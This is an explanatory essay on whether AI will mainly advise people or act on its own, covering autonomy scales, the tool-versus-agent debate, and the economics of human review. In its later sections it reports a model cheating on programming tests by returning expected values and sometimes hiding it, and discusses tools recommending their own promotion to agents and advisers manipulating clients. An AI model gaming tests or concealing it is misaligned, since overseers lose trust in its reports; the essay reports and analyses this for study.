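# Will AI mainly support human decisions or act on its own?

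## What separates a decision-support tool from an autonomous actor?

An AI decision-support tool supplies information, a prediction or a recommendation, and a person makes the decision. An autonomous actor, also called an agent, chooses actions and carries them out without a person deciding each one. For example, a navigation app that proposes a route is a decision-support tool, while a driverless taxi that picks the route and drives it is an autonomous actor.

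Engineers have argued about how to divide work between people and computers since the early days of computing, at first over narrow cases such as aircraft and air defence. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, made the question general. Software companies have connected these models to email, files, web browsers and business systems, so a model that could once only draft a letter can now send it.

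### One loan, five stages

Most systems fall between pure advice and independent action. The range has five stages: the AI informs, recommends, acts after approval, acts under supervision, or acts alone. Suppose someone asks a bank for €10,000 to replace a car, and the bank's AI system can read loan applications.

| Stage | What the AI system does | Who sets the goal | Who chooses | Who can stop the loan |
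|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informs | Gathers income and debts, estimates the chance of default | The bank's managers | The loan officer | The officer, by doing nothing |
| Recommends | Adds a verdict, such as "lend at 7 per cent" | The bank's managers | The officer, with the verdict in view | The officer, by doing nothing |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the contract and payment, executes both once the officer agrees | The bank's managers | The AI proposes, the officer accepts or refuses | The officer, by refusing |
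| Acts under supervision | Accepts or rejects applicants and pays out while the officer watches | The bank's managers | The AI | The officer, if quick enough |
| Acts alone | Does the same with nobody watching single cases | The bank's managers, in broad terms | The AI | The managers, by shutting the system off |

Even an AI system that acts alone works towards a goal that somebody gave it, but goals differ in how much they leave the system to decide. A loan officer who wants an estimate of default risk asks a narrow question. A manager who tells the system to keep losses under 2 per cent leaves it to choose the cut-offs and interest rates, which determine who gets a loan and on what terms.

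Systems that act after a person approves are hard to classify. If a loan officer must approve each contract before the AI system acts on it, the system is formally a decision-support tool. But if the officer approves two hundred contracts in a morning without really checking them, the approval is only nominal, and the AI system is making the decisions.

In the European Union, an officer supervising consumer loan decisions also has to catch a bad approval before the contract is concluded. The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2023/2225* (2023), which covers consumer credit, bars a lender from later cancelling an agreement because the lender got the credit check wrong, unless the borrower knowingly withheld or falsified information.

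A wrongful rejection is easier to reopen. If the credit check involves automated processing of personal data, the applicant can demand an explanation, give their own view and request a review of the decision. These rules apply from 20 November 2026, according to the European Parliament's *Consumer credits* (2023), a summary of the act. Spain had still not adopted them in October, when Brussels gave it two more months, according to Qué!'s *Bruselas da dos meses a España para adaptar el crédito al consumo* (2026). A review happens only when an applicant asks for one, so the right does not put a person into every decision. The right applies at every stage, whether a bank's loan officer reads a computed default score or the bank has no loan officers at all.

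### Loops and levels

Writers on weapons use their own terms for the later stages. *Losing Humanity* (2012), Human Rights Watch's case for banning autonomous weapons, distinguishes three types. A human-in-the-loop weapon can select targets and deliver force only on a human command, a human-on-the-loop weapon does both while an operator watches and can override it, and a human-out-of-the-loop weapon needs no human input. Outside the military, a human in the loop likewise must approve each action, and a human on the loop watches and can intervene. The report counts a supervised weapon as fully autonomous if the supervision is so limited that the operator is effectively out of the loop, and the same caution applies to banks. Whether someone is on the loop depends on what they can see and how long they have to react, not on their job title.

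Engineers have preferred numbered scales. The best-known began with *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely controlled undersea vehicles. It proposed ten levels because, as the textbook *Modeling Human–System Interaction* explains, people at the time tended to think of a system as either automated or not. The car industry's levels of self-driving are based on the same idea. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for rating the agents that companies build for themselves, cites those driving levels as proof that a scale can serve as a basis for regulation.

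For AI agents, that framework adopts the five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025). The levels describe the user's role, which moves from operator to collaborator, consultant, approver and finally observer. They do not match the five stages of the loan one to one. Feng's approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck or is about to do something consequential, whereas the loan officer at the approval stage signs off every loan. The same label can also refer to different parties on different scales. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), which compares such scales, lists one that calls the AI the "consultant", the role Feng's scale gives to the user.

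The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman raises a more basic objection. He argues that a machine can do more without a person controlling less. Tong (2026), in *From Augmentation to Symbiosis*, illustrates this with a digital camera, which senses the light and steadies the image by itself while the photographer keeps control of the picture. This is a good objection to any scale that measures how much work the machine does, but the five stages measure who decides. An AI system might process four hundred pages of bank statements and still be at the informing stage, while a crude rule that rejects everyone under 21 can act alone.

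### The same model in either role

Feng and colleagues argue that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. They imagine asking one agent, with the same model, tools and computer at every level of autonomy, to help a user understand how generative AI has affected the American economy since 2022. At the lowest level, the user plans the work and opens the browser, and the agent suggests search terms or summarises a report when asked. At the middle level, the agent plans and does the research but keeps consulting the user about which literature to explore. At the highest level, the agent delivers a finished report with code and figures, and the user can only read its activity logs and press an emergency off-switch.

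Commercial products already work much like this thought experiment. Anthropic's *trustworthy agents*, which describes how the company behind Claude designs its products, divides an agent into four parts: the model, a "harness" of instructions and guardrails, the tools it can use, and the environment it runs in. Anthropic gives the example of an expenses claim: "Without tools, Claude can read the receipt but not file it." Users also set the permission for each action to always allow, needs approval or block. Someone might let Claude read their calendar freely but insist on approving every invitation it sends, so the same model acts alone on one task and needs approval for another.

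Claude Code, the company's programming agent, blurs the stages further. In its Plan Mode, the user is first in the loop, reviewing and approving a whole plan before anything happens, and then on the loop, able to interrupt while the agent carries it out.

A tool's autonomy also depends on its users' habits. Claude Code asks by default for approval of each action, but experienced users more often switch that off and interrupt when something goes wrong. The model also affects its own autonomy by sometimes stopping to ask a question. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) describes autonomy as "co-constructed by the model, the user, and the product", and concludes that tests before release cannot fully capture it. In the loan example, the bank could switch its system from recommending to acting alone by changing a setting, without any advance in AI.

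Developers can always give a model less autonomy than it could handle, but its reliability limits how much they can safely give it. If a system misjudges one loan applicant in five, a bank will keep it at the advisory stages to avoid losing money on bad loans. Feng and colleagues accept that capability influences autonomy, and their claim is best read as covering the choices that remain once a model is good enough for the job. They also warn against overstating small differences in autonomy level. An agent that needs just one easy approval before it can earn money poses nearly the same risks as one that needs none.

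### Delegating a task and giving up authority

Moving along the range means delegating more, which is giving an AI system a task, and the choices it involves, to complete with little further human input. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) similarly defines delegation as "the transfer of task execution authority to a system". *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), by Google DeepMind researchers Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, sets a stricter definition, under which delegation must assign responsibility and make someone accountable for the result, as well as split a job into pieces and pass them on.

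They argue that how much freedom an AI system gets should depend on the task, including, among other things, how bad a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, and whether anyone can undo it. Sending an email is irreversible, unlike drafting one. Financial trades are also irreversible, as is an approved loan under the European rule on concluded contracts.

AI agents can delegate work to other agents, and in Feng's scheme the "user" who approves an action may itself be an AI system. Software can also delegate to people. Ride-hailing software, for example, assigns jobs to drivers and sets the measures of their performance, so the system decides and a person carries out the action. Tomašev and colleagues cite a growing literature that links such management to stress and worse jobs. They also worry that in long chains of delegation, where each agent complies with the one before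 it, a small misreading of the original request will be passed on to the last agent. The person who made the request may have decided very little of what that agent does.

Delegating tasks to AI is different from giving it authority over society. A bank that delegates its lending can take the work back, courts and regulators have authority over the bank, and a parliament can rewrite the law on credit. A handover would be a lasting transfer of authority over society's important decisions from people to AI, as if an AI system wrote the lending rules for a whole country and nobody kept the power to overrule it. In principle, a society could delegate nearly every task and still keep authority, as long as people could revoke the arrangement. Keeping it in practice might be harder, since people who have stopped doing the work may lose the skill to judge it. Tomašev and colleagues observe that a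 fully autonomous agent would need people's trust in moral decisions, and add that people may never choose to permit that.

### Licklider's partnership

Many people hope for something between the two roles, a partnership in which people and machines think together. The classic statement of that hope is *Man-Computer Symbiosis*, by the American psychologist J. C. R. Licklider (1960). He compared the partnership to that of the fig tree and the insect that pollinates it, neither of which can live without the other. Computers of his day could solve only problems that people had fully formulated beforehand. Licklider wanted them to help formulate problems, and to do it fast enough to be useful in situations such as battle.

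In his division of labour, people would set the goals, form the hypotheses, choose the criteria, evaluate the results and step in when something very improbable happened. Machines would do the routine work that prepares for a decision. He gave machines "a clearly secondary status" in diagnosis and pattern recognition, which is the work the bank's AI system does when it estimates a default.

Licklider's evidence was a study of his own working day. In the spring and summer of 1957, he tried to record what he did during the hours he regarded as work, and found that he spent about 85 per cent of his "thinking" time getting into a position to think. Once, he needed to compare six experiments on how well listeners understand speech over noise. No two experimenters had measured the noise in the same way, so he spent several hours making the figures comparable, then saw the answer in seconds. He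 also noticed that he often chose what to attempt by how much clerical work it would take. Licklider admitted that a sample of one proves little about other people, but the study explains why he thought a machine could take over most of the hours in intellectual work and leave the judgement to people.

Tong reads this as a vision of "co-equal partnership" and contrasts it with the work of Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 treated the computer as a tool for extending human ability. But Licklider's scheme is nearer to decision support than the word "symbiosis" suggests. Although he wanted to think with a computer as one thinks with a colleague, the computer would never set the goals or evaluate the results, so it would hardly be an equal.

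Licklider did not expect the partnership to be permanent. He thought people would set the goals "at least in the early years", and he was content to concede "dominance in the distant future of cerebration to machines alone" after a fairly long interim. A study group working on Air Force research had estimated that machines alone would do little thinking of military significance before 1980. Licklider reckoned that this left about five years to develop the partnership and fifteen to use it, though "the 15 may be 10 or 500". He also wrote that people give other people a goal but give computers a course to follow, which would have to change, and today's agents do take goals.

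### Three meanings of "mainly"

Licklider expected AI mainly to support human decisions, and also expected machines to end up dominant. He could hold both views because "mainly" has several meanings.

"Mainly" can refer to the number of uses, but these are hard to count because it is unclear what counts as one use. A person may ask a chatbot a single question about a mortgage, while an agent may edit three hundred files to finish one programming job. Anthropic's study of agents sampled individual tool calls (each time an agent uses a piece of software), and the company acknowledges that this gives extra weight to jobs with many steps.

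"Mainly" can also refer to the most consequential decisions. A bank's staff might ask a chatbot ten thousand questions a month and decide for themselves each time, while another AI system decides all loan applications unattended. AI at that bank mainly supports decisions if we count uses, but it mainly makes the decisions that matter to loan applicants. The reverse can also happen, as when AI agents send millions of meeting reminders while ministers still set the budget themselves.

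Figures on how people use AI today cannot settle how people and AI will divide decisions in the long run, after companies, governments and the public have adjusted to what AI can do. Someone who accepts all of this year's figures can still agree with Licklider that the partnership is temporary, or believe that people will always keep the important decisions because they refuse to give them up.

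## Can an AI that only advises be as capable as one that acts?

People who insist on making the important decisions themselves may have to settle for weaker AI. AI safety researchers, who call a decision-support system a "tool", have debated this for more than a decade.

### Karnofsky's case for tools

The best-known case for tools is Holden Karnofsky's *Thoughts on the singularity institute (SI)* (2012). It explains why GiveWell, the charity evaluator he then co-directed, did not recommend the Singularity Institute, a charity that worked on the dangers of advanced AI. The institute expected artificial general intelligence (AGI), a computer vastly more intelligent than people in every relevant way, to be an agent with a goal, and it wanted to make sure the goal was good. Karnofsky replied that an AGI did not have to pursue a goal.

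His example was Google Maps, which plans routes far better than he could. It scores several routes on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best. A driver who dislikes the route can change the settings or ignore it. The program gains nothing when the driver follows its advice, so it has no reason to trick anyone.

In this account, tools and agents both start by calculating which action would maximise some quantity, given the available data. A tool then displays that action, along with its likely consequences and the alternatives, while an agent carries it out. Wherever programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can have the system display the answer instead of acting on it. Karnofsky pointed out that IBM's Watson, which played the quiz show *Jeopardy!* as an agent, could just as easily have listed its top answers with a score for each.

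He concluded that a tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work". He argued that practically all software could already run as a tool, and that software kept overtaking people in new areas. He also suspected, without much confidence, that intelligence consists of listing possible actions and scoring them before carrying any out. People had told him that developers would build agents anyway, to get ahead of their rivals. He thought that would be reckless, and that the remedy was security measures to stop those developers.

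The weak point in Karnofsky's scheme is D, the data, which his tool takes as given. If the tool needs more data, it explains what to collect and why. Karnofsky allowed that programmers could let it skip human review for kinds of data collection that had proved safe. But a system that collects its own data is already choosing and carrying out some actions, and his critics think much of an AI system's ability comes from doing this.

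### Gwern's reply

The fullest reply is *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, by the pseudonymous essayist Gwern. It argues partly on economic grounds that waiting for slow human steps is costly, but its more original claim is that agents will also be more intelligent than AIs that only advise.

Gwern begins with what the essay calls a "trivial proof". An agent can do everything a tool can, because it can always decline to act and just give advice. Suppose a tool chooses among a set of messages, M, and an agent chooses among the same messages plus a set of actions, X. If V is the value of the result, then

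max V over (M and X together) ≥ max V over M alone.

Adding options can never lower the maximum, so the best agent is at least as good as the best tool.

The mathematics is correct, but it depends on the assumption that the agent knows which option is best. Gwern says this requires enough data for the agent to learn when acting does not help, and a long enough future for it to make up for what it loses by experimenting.

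A made-up example shows how much depends on the first condition. Suppose an AI system can either advise an engineer on a fault, which is worth 10, or repair the fault itself, which gains 12 if it works and loses 40 if it goes wrong. If one repair in ten goes wrong, repairing is worth 0.9 × 12 − 0.1 × 40 = 6.8 on average. An agent that estimates this rate correctly will give advice and do as well as a tool that can only advise. An agent that estimates the rate at one in fifty will expect 10.96 from repairing, make the repair, and do worse than the tool by 3.2 on average. It could learn the true rate by trial and error, which might be worthwhile for thousands of small software faults but not for a fault in a nuclear power station.

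The proof also compares finished systems, leaving out the resources needed to build them. Gwern admits that systems that learn by acting are harder to build and can need much more computing to train, so a developer with a fixed budget might still get a better system by building a tool than by building an agent. And the proof shows only that the agent is at least as good as the tool, so a reader could accept it and still believe that the two are equally intelligent, as Gwern acknowledges.

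Gwern then argues that agents are better, because a system learns more when it can choose its own data, computation and experiments. He cites a theoretical result for a simple problem, in which choosing the examples cuts the number needed to reach an error of ε from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε). For example, suppose a system must find the temperature between 0 and 1,000 degrees at which a material fails. If it gets measurements at random temperatures, it needs roughly a thousand to locate that point to within a degree or so. If it chooses each temperature to halve the remaining range, it needs ten.

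AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, first learned to predict the next move in records of human games, which brought it to the level of a professional. It then became superhuman by playing against itself and learning from wins and losses. This is reinforcement learning, in which a system tries actions and training strengthens whatever earns a reward. Self-play took AlphaGo into positions that never appeared in the human games. Gwern argues that expert records systematically leave out what happens after the worst mistakes, because experts avoid making them, so a system that learns only from those records gets no examples of it.

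Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Singularity Institute, had earlier made this argument briefly, saying that an AI "needs goals in order to decide how to think". Karnofsky quoted it and found it vague. Gwern's examples make it much more concrete, but many of them are about choices inside the computer, such as using attention to give more weight to the most relevant parts of a neural network's input, or spending more computation on harder questions. Google Maps could do both and still only display a route, so these examples are not evidence against decision support.

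AlphaGo is better evidence, but only about training. Once it had learned by playing, its developers could have had it show a human player the best move and let them choose. Its advice would have been just as good, since the whole position is visible on a Go board. The "trivial proof" also supports this: if an agent can turn itself into a tool by not acting, people can build an agent and use it as a tool.

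An AI that only advises is at a disadvantage when the information it needs comes only from acting. A programmer fixing a fault runs the program, reads the error message, changes a line and runs it again. Nobody can plan the whole sequence in advance, because each step depends on the result of the last. An advisory AI would need a person to carry out every step and report back. It could reach the same solution, but only as fast as that person worked, and only if they reported accurately.

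### A tool that recommends its own promotion

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong argues in *Tools want to become agents* that a tool AI may become an agent. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan to achieve a goal with the resources they have. Those resources include the AI itself, so for almost any goal the best plan is "turn me into an agent AI with that goal", and the more capable the AI is, the better this plan becomes. A less direct plan might create an agent as a side effect, or lead people to consult the tool constantly and always follow its advice.

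Navigation apps already come close to the last case. Gwern notes that when many drivers follow the same app, its suggestions change the traffic it was built to predict and can make that traffic worse. Each driver chooses a route, but the app strongly influences how traffic moves through the city.

Readers of Armstrong's post objected that a limited request gets a limited answer. They pointed out that someone who asks Google Maps the way to Tunbridge Wells does not get a route to Timbuktu. The reply, which seems right, was that telling a tool to suggest a plan and stop limits what the tool does but not what the plan contains. But Armstrong goes too far in concluding that the tool would be "motivated" to become an agent. A program can rank a plan first without any preference about whether someone carries it out. It would acquire something like a motive only if its training rewarded it for getting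 its plans adopted.

Even if an AI has no motive of its own, it will often suggest that people who ask for the most efficient plan let it do the job, and many will agree. If a landlord asks a chatbot how to chase late rents with the least effort, it will probably suggest automating the reminders. This may well be good advice, so the AI doesn't need to trick anyone into accepting it.

### Barak and Edelman on short and long horizons

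The computer scientists Barak and Edelman, in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*, divide AI systems into those with short-term goals and those with long-term goals, based on how long it takes to judge their results. Others can judge a bridge design or a piece of software on its own merits soon after it is finished, but a company has to carry out a ten-year strategy before anyone can be confident that it was good. The short-term group includes systems that drive cars and trade shares by themselves, so it covers many agents as well as tools.

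Some argue that the relevant comparison is between AI that pursues long-term goals and people assisted by AI that handles short-term tasks. They imagine two competing firms, one led by a human chief executive with AI engineers and advisers, and the other run entirely by AI. In the first, an AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the chief executive can follow the reasoning and check the result. In the second, the AI might choose a strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess computer that gives up its queen after analyzing millions of possible continuations, and the owners would have to trust it blindly.

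Barak and Edelman doubt that such strategies would be worth much. Weather forecasters with powerful computers easily beat simple rules of thumb when predicting a few days ahead, but their advantage shrinks to nothing as they look further ahead. If business and politics are similarly chaotic, extra intelligence will bring diminishing returns over long horizons. An AI engineer might then be far better than a human engineer, while an AI chief executive might be only slightly better than a human one, if at all.

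Barak and Edelman also cite the scores of Swedish men on the army's entrance tests. Chief executives of firms with at least 250 employees had scored about 0.85 standard deviations above the average and doctors about 1.2, although the executives earned three times as much as the doctors. If fast information processing were the key to leadership, Barak and Edelman would expect leaders to come from the top 0.1 per cent, about three standard deviations above average. This is weak evidence about AI, because Swedish men differ much less from one another than a person does from a system that can read every document in a company, and because firms also choose their leaders for charm, ambition and connections.

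Their argument about training is stronger. In reinforcement learning, a system that must complete many steps to earn a reward may seldom earn one. If each step has a 5 per cent chance of leading to a dead end, an attempt of 10 steps succeeds about 60 per cent of the time, but one of 100 steps succeeds only about 0.6 per cent of the time. Developers of game-playing AI can return to an earlier position and try again, but a company can't get back five years it has spent on a bad strategy.

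One reader objected that science also needs long-term plans. The mathematician Richard Hamilton outlined a way to prove the Poincaré conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, long before Grigori Perelman used it to complete the proof. This is a fair criticism of how Barak and Edelman sort occupations, since they class scientists' work as short-term. It weakens their point about unpredictability less, because mathematics does not change while someone is working on it, whereas markets and rival companies do.

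### The intelligence forklift

Barak extended the argument in *GPT as an “Intelligence Forklift”* (2023). A forklift has no goals, but with one he would be stronger than Olga Liashchuk, a strongwoman who can carry 300 kilograms. He suggests thinking of GPT models, the kind behind ChatGPT, as adding intelligence in the same way. Their developers train them mainly to predict how a text continues, and many problems can take that form. For example, a model that could read a year's physics papers and predict the next one would be doing physics.

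When readers brought up Gwern's essay, Barak agreed that people would build agents and that the agents would be useful. He did not think that a human must always be in the loop. He argued that a model's intelligence comes mainly from learning to predict a fixed body of data. This training had taken about 99.9 per cent of the computing for a model such as GPT-3.5, and developers had then added a light "adapter" to turn it into a chatbot. A model cannot take trillions of learning steps if it has to act and wait for a reward each time.

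If this is right, advisers and agents built on the same model should be about equally intelligent. But a training stage's share of computing is a poor measure of what it contributes. A short period of practice can turn someone who has read every book about surgery into someone who can operate. One of Barak's readers argued that it is very easy to turn a predictive model into an agent, and that competition pushes developers to do so.

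### Many services, or a scientist without goals

Some researchers have tried to design advanced AI that would not need a powerful general agent. *Reframing Superintelligence* (Drexler, 2019) proposes "comprehensive AI services", a large collection of systems that each perform a limited task. Its main example is a translation system, which might benefit from superhuman knowledge of history, chemistry and psychology but would use that knowledge only to translate a text, and then stop. One service would develop new services, so the collection as a whole could become as general as any single agent.

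Medical research, for instance, involves developing techniques, running experiments, judging proposals and allocating money. Drexler thinks that different AI systems could take on these tasks and check one another's work, with people overseeing the funding and the clinical trials. Separate systems could compete to suggest plans and to find faults in them. To address the worry that advisers will manipulate their clients, he says developers can train an adviser to predict what would happen if the client took each option, without rewarding it for getting the client to choose a particular one. He warns, however, that competition may still favour systems whose messages are appealing rather than true.

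Drexler's scheme includes agents with limited tasks among the services. He expects that people will also build general agents unless someone prevents it, since the services would make them easier to build. He adds that linked services might start to behave like an agent without anyone intending it. But he argues that a general agent would add little value to a world that already had the services.

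*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), by the deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio and colleagues, proposes a "Scientist AI" that would try to explain the world, with no goal of changing it or pleasing the user. It would have two parts: a world model that generates theories to explain the data, and an inference machine that uses those theories to answer questions. Both would track their own uncertainty, so when several theories fit the data, the answer would reflect all of them. The paper sets out a research plan and does not show that such a system could match the agents that companies are building.

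If Gwern's argument is right, an AI that only advises would probably be slowed down by waiting for others to act. A Scientist AI could suggest which experiment would best distinguish between two theories, but a person or another machine would have to run it. The delay might hardly matter in fields where experiments take months, but it would matter a great deal in programming, where a test takes seconds.

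Bengio and colleagues also want to use their Scientist AI as a guardrail for agents. It would estimate the probability that an agent's proposed action would cause harm, and the action would go ahead only if the estimate was low enough. The Scientist AI would only advise, but it would be part of a larger system that acts without a person deciding on each action.

### What today's systems show

Today's leading AI systems combine the methods that both sides relied on. Companies first train a model to predict text and other recorded data. They then apply reinforcement learning, often on mathematics and programming problems whose answers a computer can check, and connect the model to tools such as a web browser.

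Karnofsky was right that developers could offer the same system as a tool or an agent, as the permission settings in Anthropic's products show. His view that AI would be built as tools by default has held up less well. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the online supplement to a 2025 book by Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, lists companies that were already openly trying to build agents. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote in January 2025 that the first agents might "join the workforce" that year, and Microsoft devoted its developer conference to the "age of AI agents".

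Karnofsky's belief that a tool would have no reason to deceive its user also looks doubtful. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an Anthropic model from 2025, sometimes cheated on programming tasks by writing code that just returned the values the tests checked for. The supplement reports that, according to users, the model sometimes hid this, and attributes the behavior to training that rewarded any solution that passed. Google Maps does not do this because nobody trained it with rewards for passing tests. Asking a model like Claude 3.7 Sonnet only for advice would not remove the problem, since a person who copied its code would get the same fake solution.

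Gwern was right that letting models act during training would make them more capable, and companies now use far more computing power for reinforcement learning than when Barak gave his figure of 99.9 per cent. But Gwern's essay also describes a tool as limited to its best guess from a fixed set of data, and training on prediction alone produced models that guessed well enough to translate, summarise and program. The models also learned something about being an agent, because people with goals wrote much of the text they were trained on. Gwern had considered it mostly theoretical that a tool might start to plan like an agent, until GPT-3, trained only to predict text, proved able to imitate agents.

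The two kinds of training also help each other, which weakens the argument about dead ends. A model that has learned from human text already takes mostly sensible steps. If this cuts the chance of a dead end at each step from 5 per cent to 0.1 per cent, the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 0.6 per cent to about 90 per cent, and reinforcement learning has plenty of successes to reinforce. Agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

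Drexler expected fairly specialised systems, but a single language model can now translate, write code and answer medical questions. That makes a general agent easier to build than his scheme implied, although developers still divide large jobs among several models with limited tasks.

No one has properly tested Barak and Edelman's main claim. A day of programming takes much longer than a chess move, but it still produces software that someone can check. Developers can give a model thousands of such tasks and reward the successes. They cannot run a company for ten years thousands of times, so an AI chief executive, like an AI adviser, would have to learn about decisions of that kind mostly from records of what people did.

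## Does it pay more to assist people or to replace them?

Even if an AI adviser and an AI agent are equally intelligent, a company may earn more from the agent, because it doesn't have to pay someone to approve each step or wait while they do it. This gives companies a reason to replace people as AI improves. But people may add more value than they cost, and the arrangement that earns a company the most may be bad for its workers or customers.

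### The slow human step

Suppose a report takes eight hours to write and two to review. An AI system takes over the writing, and a person still does the review.

| | Writing | Human review | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 8 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours |
| AI writes 100 times faster | 4.8 minutes | 2 hours | 2.08 hours |
| AI writes 1,000 times faster | 29 seconds | 2 hours | 2.008 hours |
| AI writes 100 times faster, nobody reviews | 4.8 minutes | None | 0.08 hours |

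With the first AI system, the job goes nearly five times faster, and human review accounts for 96 per cent of the remaining time. Making the AI another ten times faster saves only about four minutes, but dropping the review makes the job 26 times faster. Without AI, dropping the review would have saved only a fifth of the time. A company therefore gains more from removing the reviewer as the AI writes faster.

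Computer scientists call the general rule Amdahl's law. If AI does a share p of a job k times faster, the whole job goes faster by a factor of

1 / ((1 − p) + p/k),

which can never exceed 1/(1 − p), or five in this example.

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* applies Amdahl's law to high-frequency trading, in which programs buy and sell shares in a fraction of a second. If a human overseer causes half the delay in each decision, no improvement to the program can make decisions more than twice as fast. Gwern argues that no profitable firm in this business can involve many people in its trading decisions, so when a program goes wrong, people struggle to step in before the losses mount. In 2012, the American trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $400 million in under an hour because of faulty software.

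### When review is worth its cost

A company that cares only about profit should keep a human review as long as the losses it prevents exceed its cost and delay:

e × c × L > W + D

Here e is the share of the AI's reports that contain a serious error, c is the share of those errors that the reviewer catches, and L is the loss from each error that gets through. W is the cost of the reviewer's time, and D is the cost of the delay.

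Suppose the two hours of review cost €120 and the delay costs €30. An error costs €5,000, and the reviewer catches four in five. If 5 per cent of the AI's reports contain an error, each review prevents €200 of losses on average and costs €150, so the company should keep it. If the AI improves and only 2 per cent contain an error, each review prevents €80 of losses on average, and the company saves money by dropping it. The break-even error rate is 3.75 per cent. If each error cost €100,000, review would save money until the AI made fewer than one error in about 530 reports.

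Companies can also review only some of the work. Suppose the AI's error rate is 2 per cent, but half the errors are in the tenth of reports that deal with unusual clients. One in ten of those reports contains an error, so reviewing each report prevents €400 of losses on average, compared with about €44 for each of the others. The most profitable arrangement is for the AI to handle ordinary cases alone and for people to check the unusual ones.

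### More code, but few more releases

Software development is a good test of the argument because programmers adopted AI early and their work leaves detailed records. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. Together, three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work unattended, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 180 per cent, the number of projects developers worked on by 50 per cent, and releases of finished software by only 30 per cent.

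Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to human work at later stages, such as reviewing changes and preparing a release. In their model, each stage combines the output of the previous stage with new effort. They chose the model's two parameters to fit the figures for autocomplete. With those values, if output at one stage grows by a factor of A, output at the next grows by a factor of

(0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3).

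Even if A were infinite, this would be only about 1.59, so unlimited code would raise output at the next stage by 59 per cent. This limit is much lower than the fivefold gain in the report example because the model holds human effort at the later stages fixed. In practice, a developer who spends less time writing code can spend more time reviewing it.

The study gives good evidence that AI caused much of the increase in coding, although the developers chose when to adopt the tools. People might adopt new tools just when they are about to work harder anyway, so Demirer and colleagues checked developers who bought a GitHub subscription without AI features and found no lasting increase in their commits. The evidence that human bottlenecks hold back releases is weaker, because the model fits two parameters to only five numbers and releases may lag behind the code.

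Another bottleneck may come after release. Developers were adding about 100,000 new apps a month to Apple's App Store by April 2026, up from between 30,000 and 50,000 before the 2025 surge. But the new apps together attracted no more ratings in their first three months than earlier ones had, and the share with fewer than ten ratings rose from about 79 to 86 per cent. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have time to find and try them. If people lack the time, customers are the slow human step, and companies cannot remove that step.

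However, a company can remove its reviewers, and one has partly done so. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer set a goal in June 2025 of doubling output per engineer with AI. The study covered 196,212 pull requests (proposed changes to code) from 802 developers. By April 2026, the average developer produced 44 pull requests a month, up from 21 in early 2025, and AI wrote about 90 per cent of them.

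The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had twice as many to check. The firm coped mostly by giving reviews to AI. The share of pull requests that any person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. People wrote comments on only 21 per cent, down from 39 per cent. Developers did not have to reverse a larger share of changes, so the firm had little visible reason to return reviews to people. But the reversal rate doesn't measure slower damage, such as code that becomes hard to maintain.

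He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI, allowing for changes among co-workers over the same months. Output grew by a factor of 2.09, and their main estimate attributes a factor of 1.46 to AI. Two methods designed for cases where people adopt a tool at different times gave average gains of only about 14 and 18 per cent, neither statistically significant at the usual 5 per cent level. The researchers think these methods understate a gain that grows with use. AI very probably raised output at this firm, but the size of the gain is uncertain.

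The two studies differ on why the gains grow. At He's firm, they grew as developers used AI more. AI users showed no clear extra gain when better models came out, though few non-users remained for comparison. Among early users of Claude Code, Demirer and colleagues found that the gains levelled off and then jumped when Anthropic released a better model. If Demirer and colleagues are right, the pressure on human reviewers will keep rising even at firms that have already learned to use the tools.

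### What people still add

When one stage of work delays all the others, human effort at that stage is valuable. People who expect AI mainly to assist workers argue that humans and machines have different strengths, so a company gets the most from combining them. They also point to tacit knowledge, which people use but cannot fully put into words. A loan officer might sense from conversations with customers that a local employer is in trouble, long before the bank has any data on it.

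Responsibility is also hard to transfer to an AI system. An engineer who approves an unsafe bridge can lose their licence, which gives them a strong reason to check the design, but an AI system faces no such penalty. The company that uses the system can still be liable, but a client may want a named person to answer for the work.

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) shows that assistance can pay, but the study also weakens the argument from tacit knowledge. It covers 5,172 customer support workers whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages, starting in 2020. The assistant suggested replies, and the worker decided what to send. A comparison with workers still waiting for the assistant found that it raised the number of problems solved per hour by 15 per cent on average.

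This is fairly strong evidence that the assistant caused the gain. Less experienced workers benefited most, while the best workers became only slightly faster and the quality of their work fell a little. The assistant had learned from records of successful conversations, so it could pass on some of the best workers' methods to beginners without anyone having to write them down. The study measured the 15 per cent gain with an early language model, so the figure is not an estimate for current models. The study did not test AI answering customers alone, so it cannot show that assisting these workers paid better than replacing them.

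In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor predict that companies will keep AI under human control, because poorly controlled AI makes too many mistakes to be good business. More and more human work would then consist of telling AI systems what to do and supervising them. They also argue that AI will spread through the economy over decades, as electricity did, however fast the models improve. Factories took about forty years to get the full benefit of electric motors because their owners had to reorganise their buildings and the way people worked.

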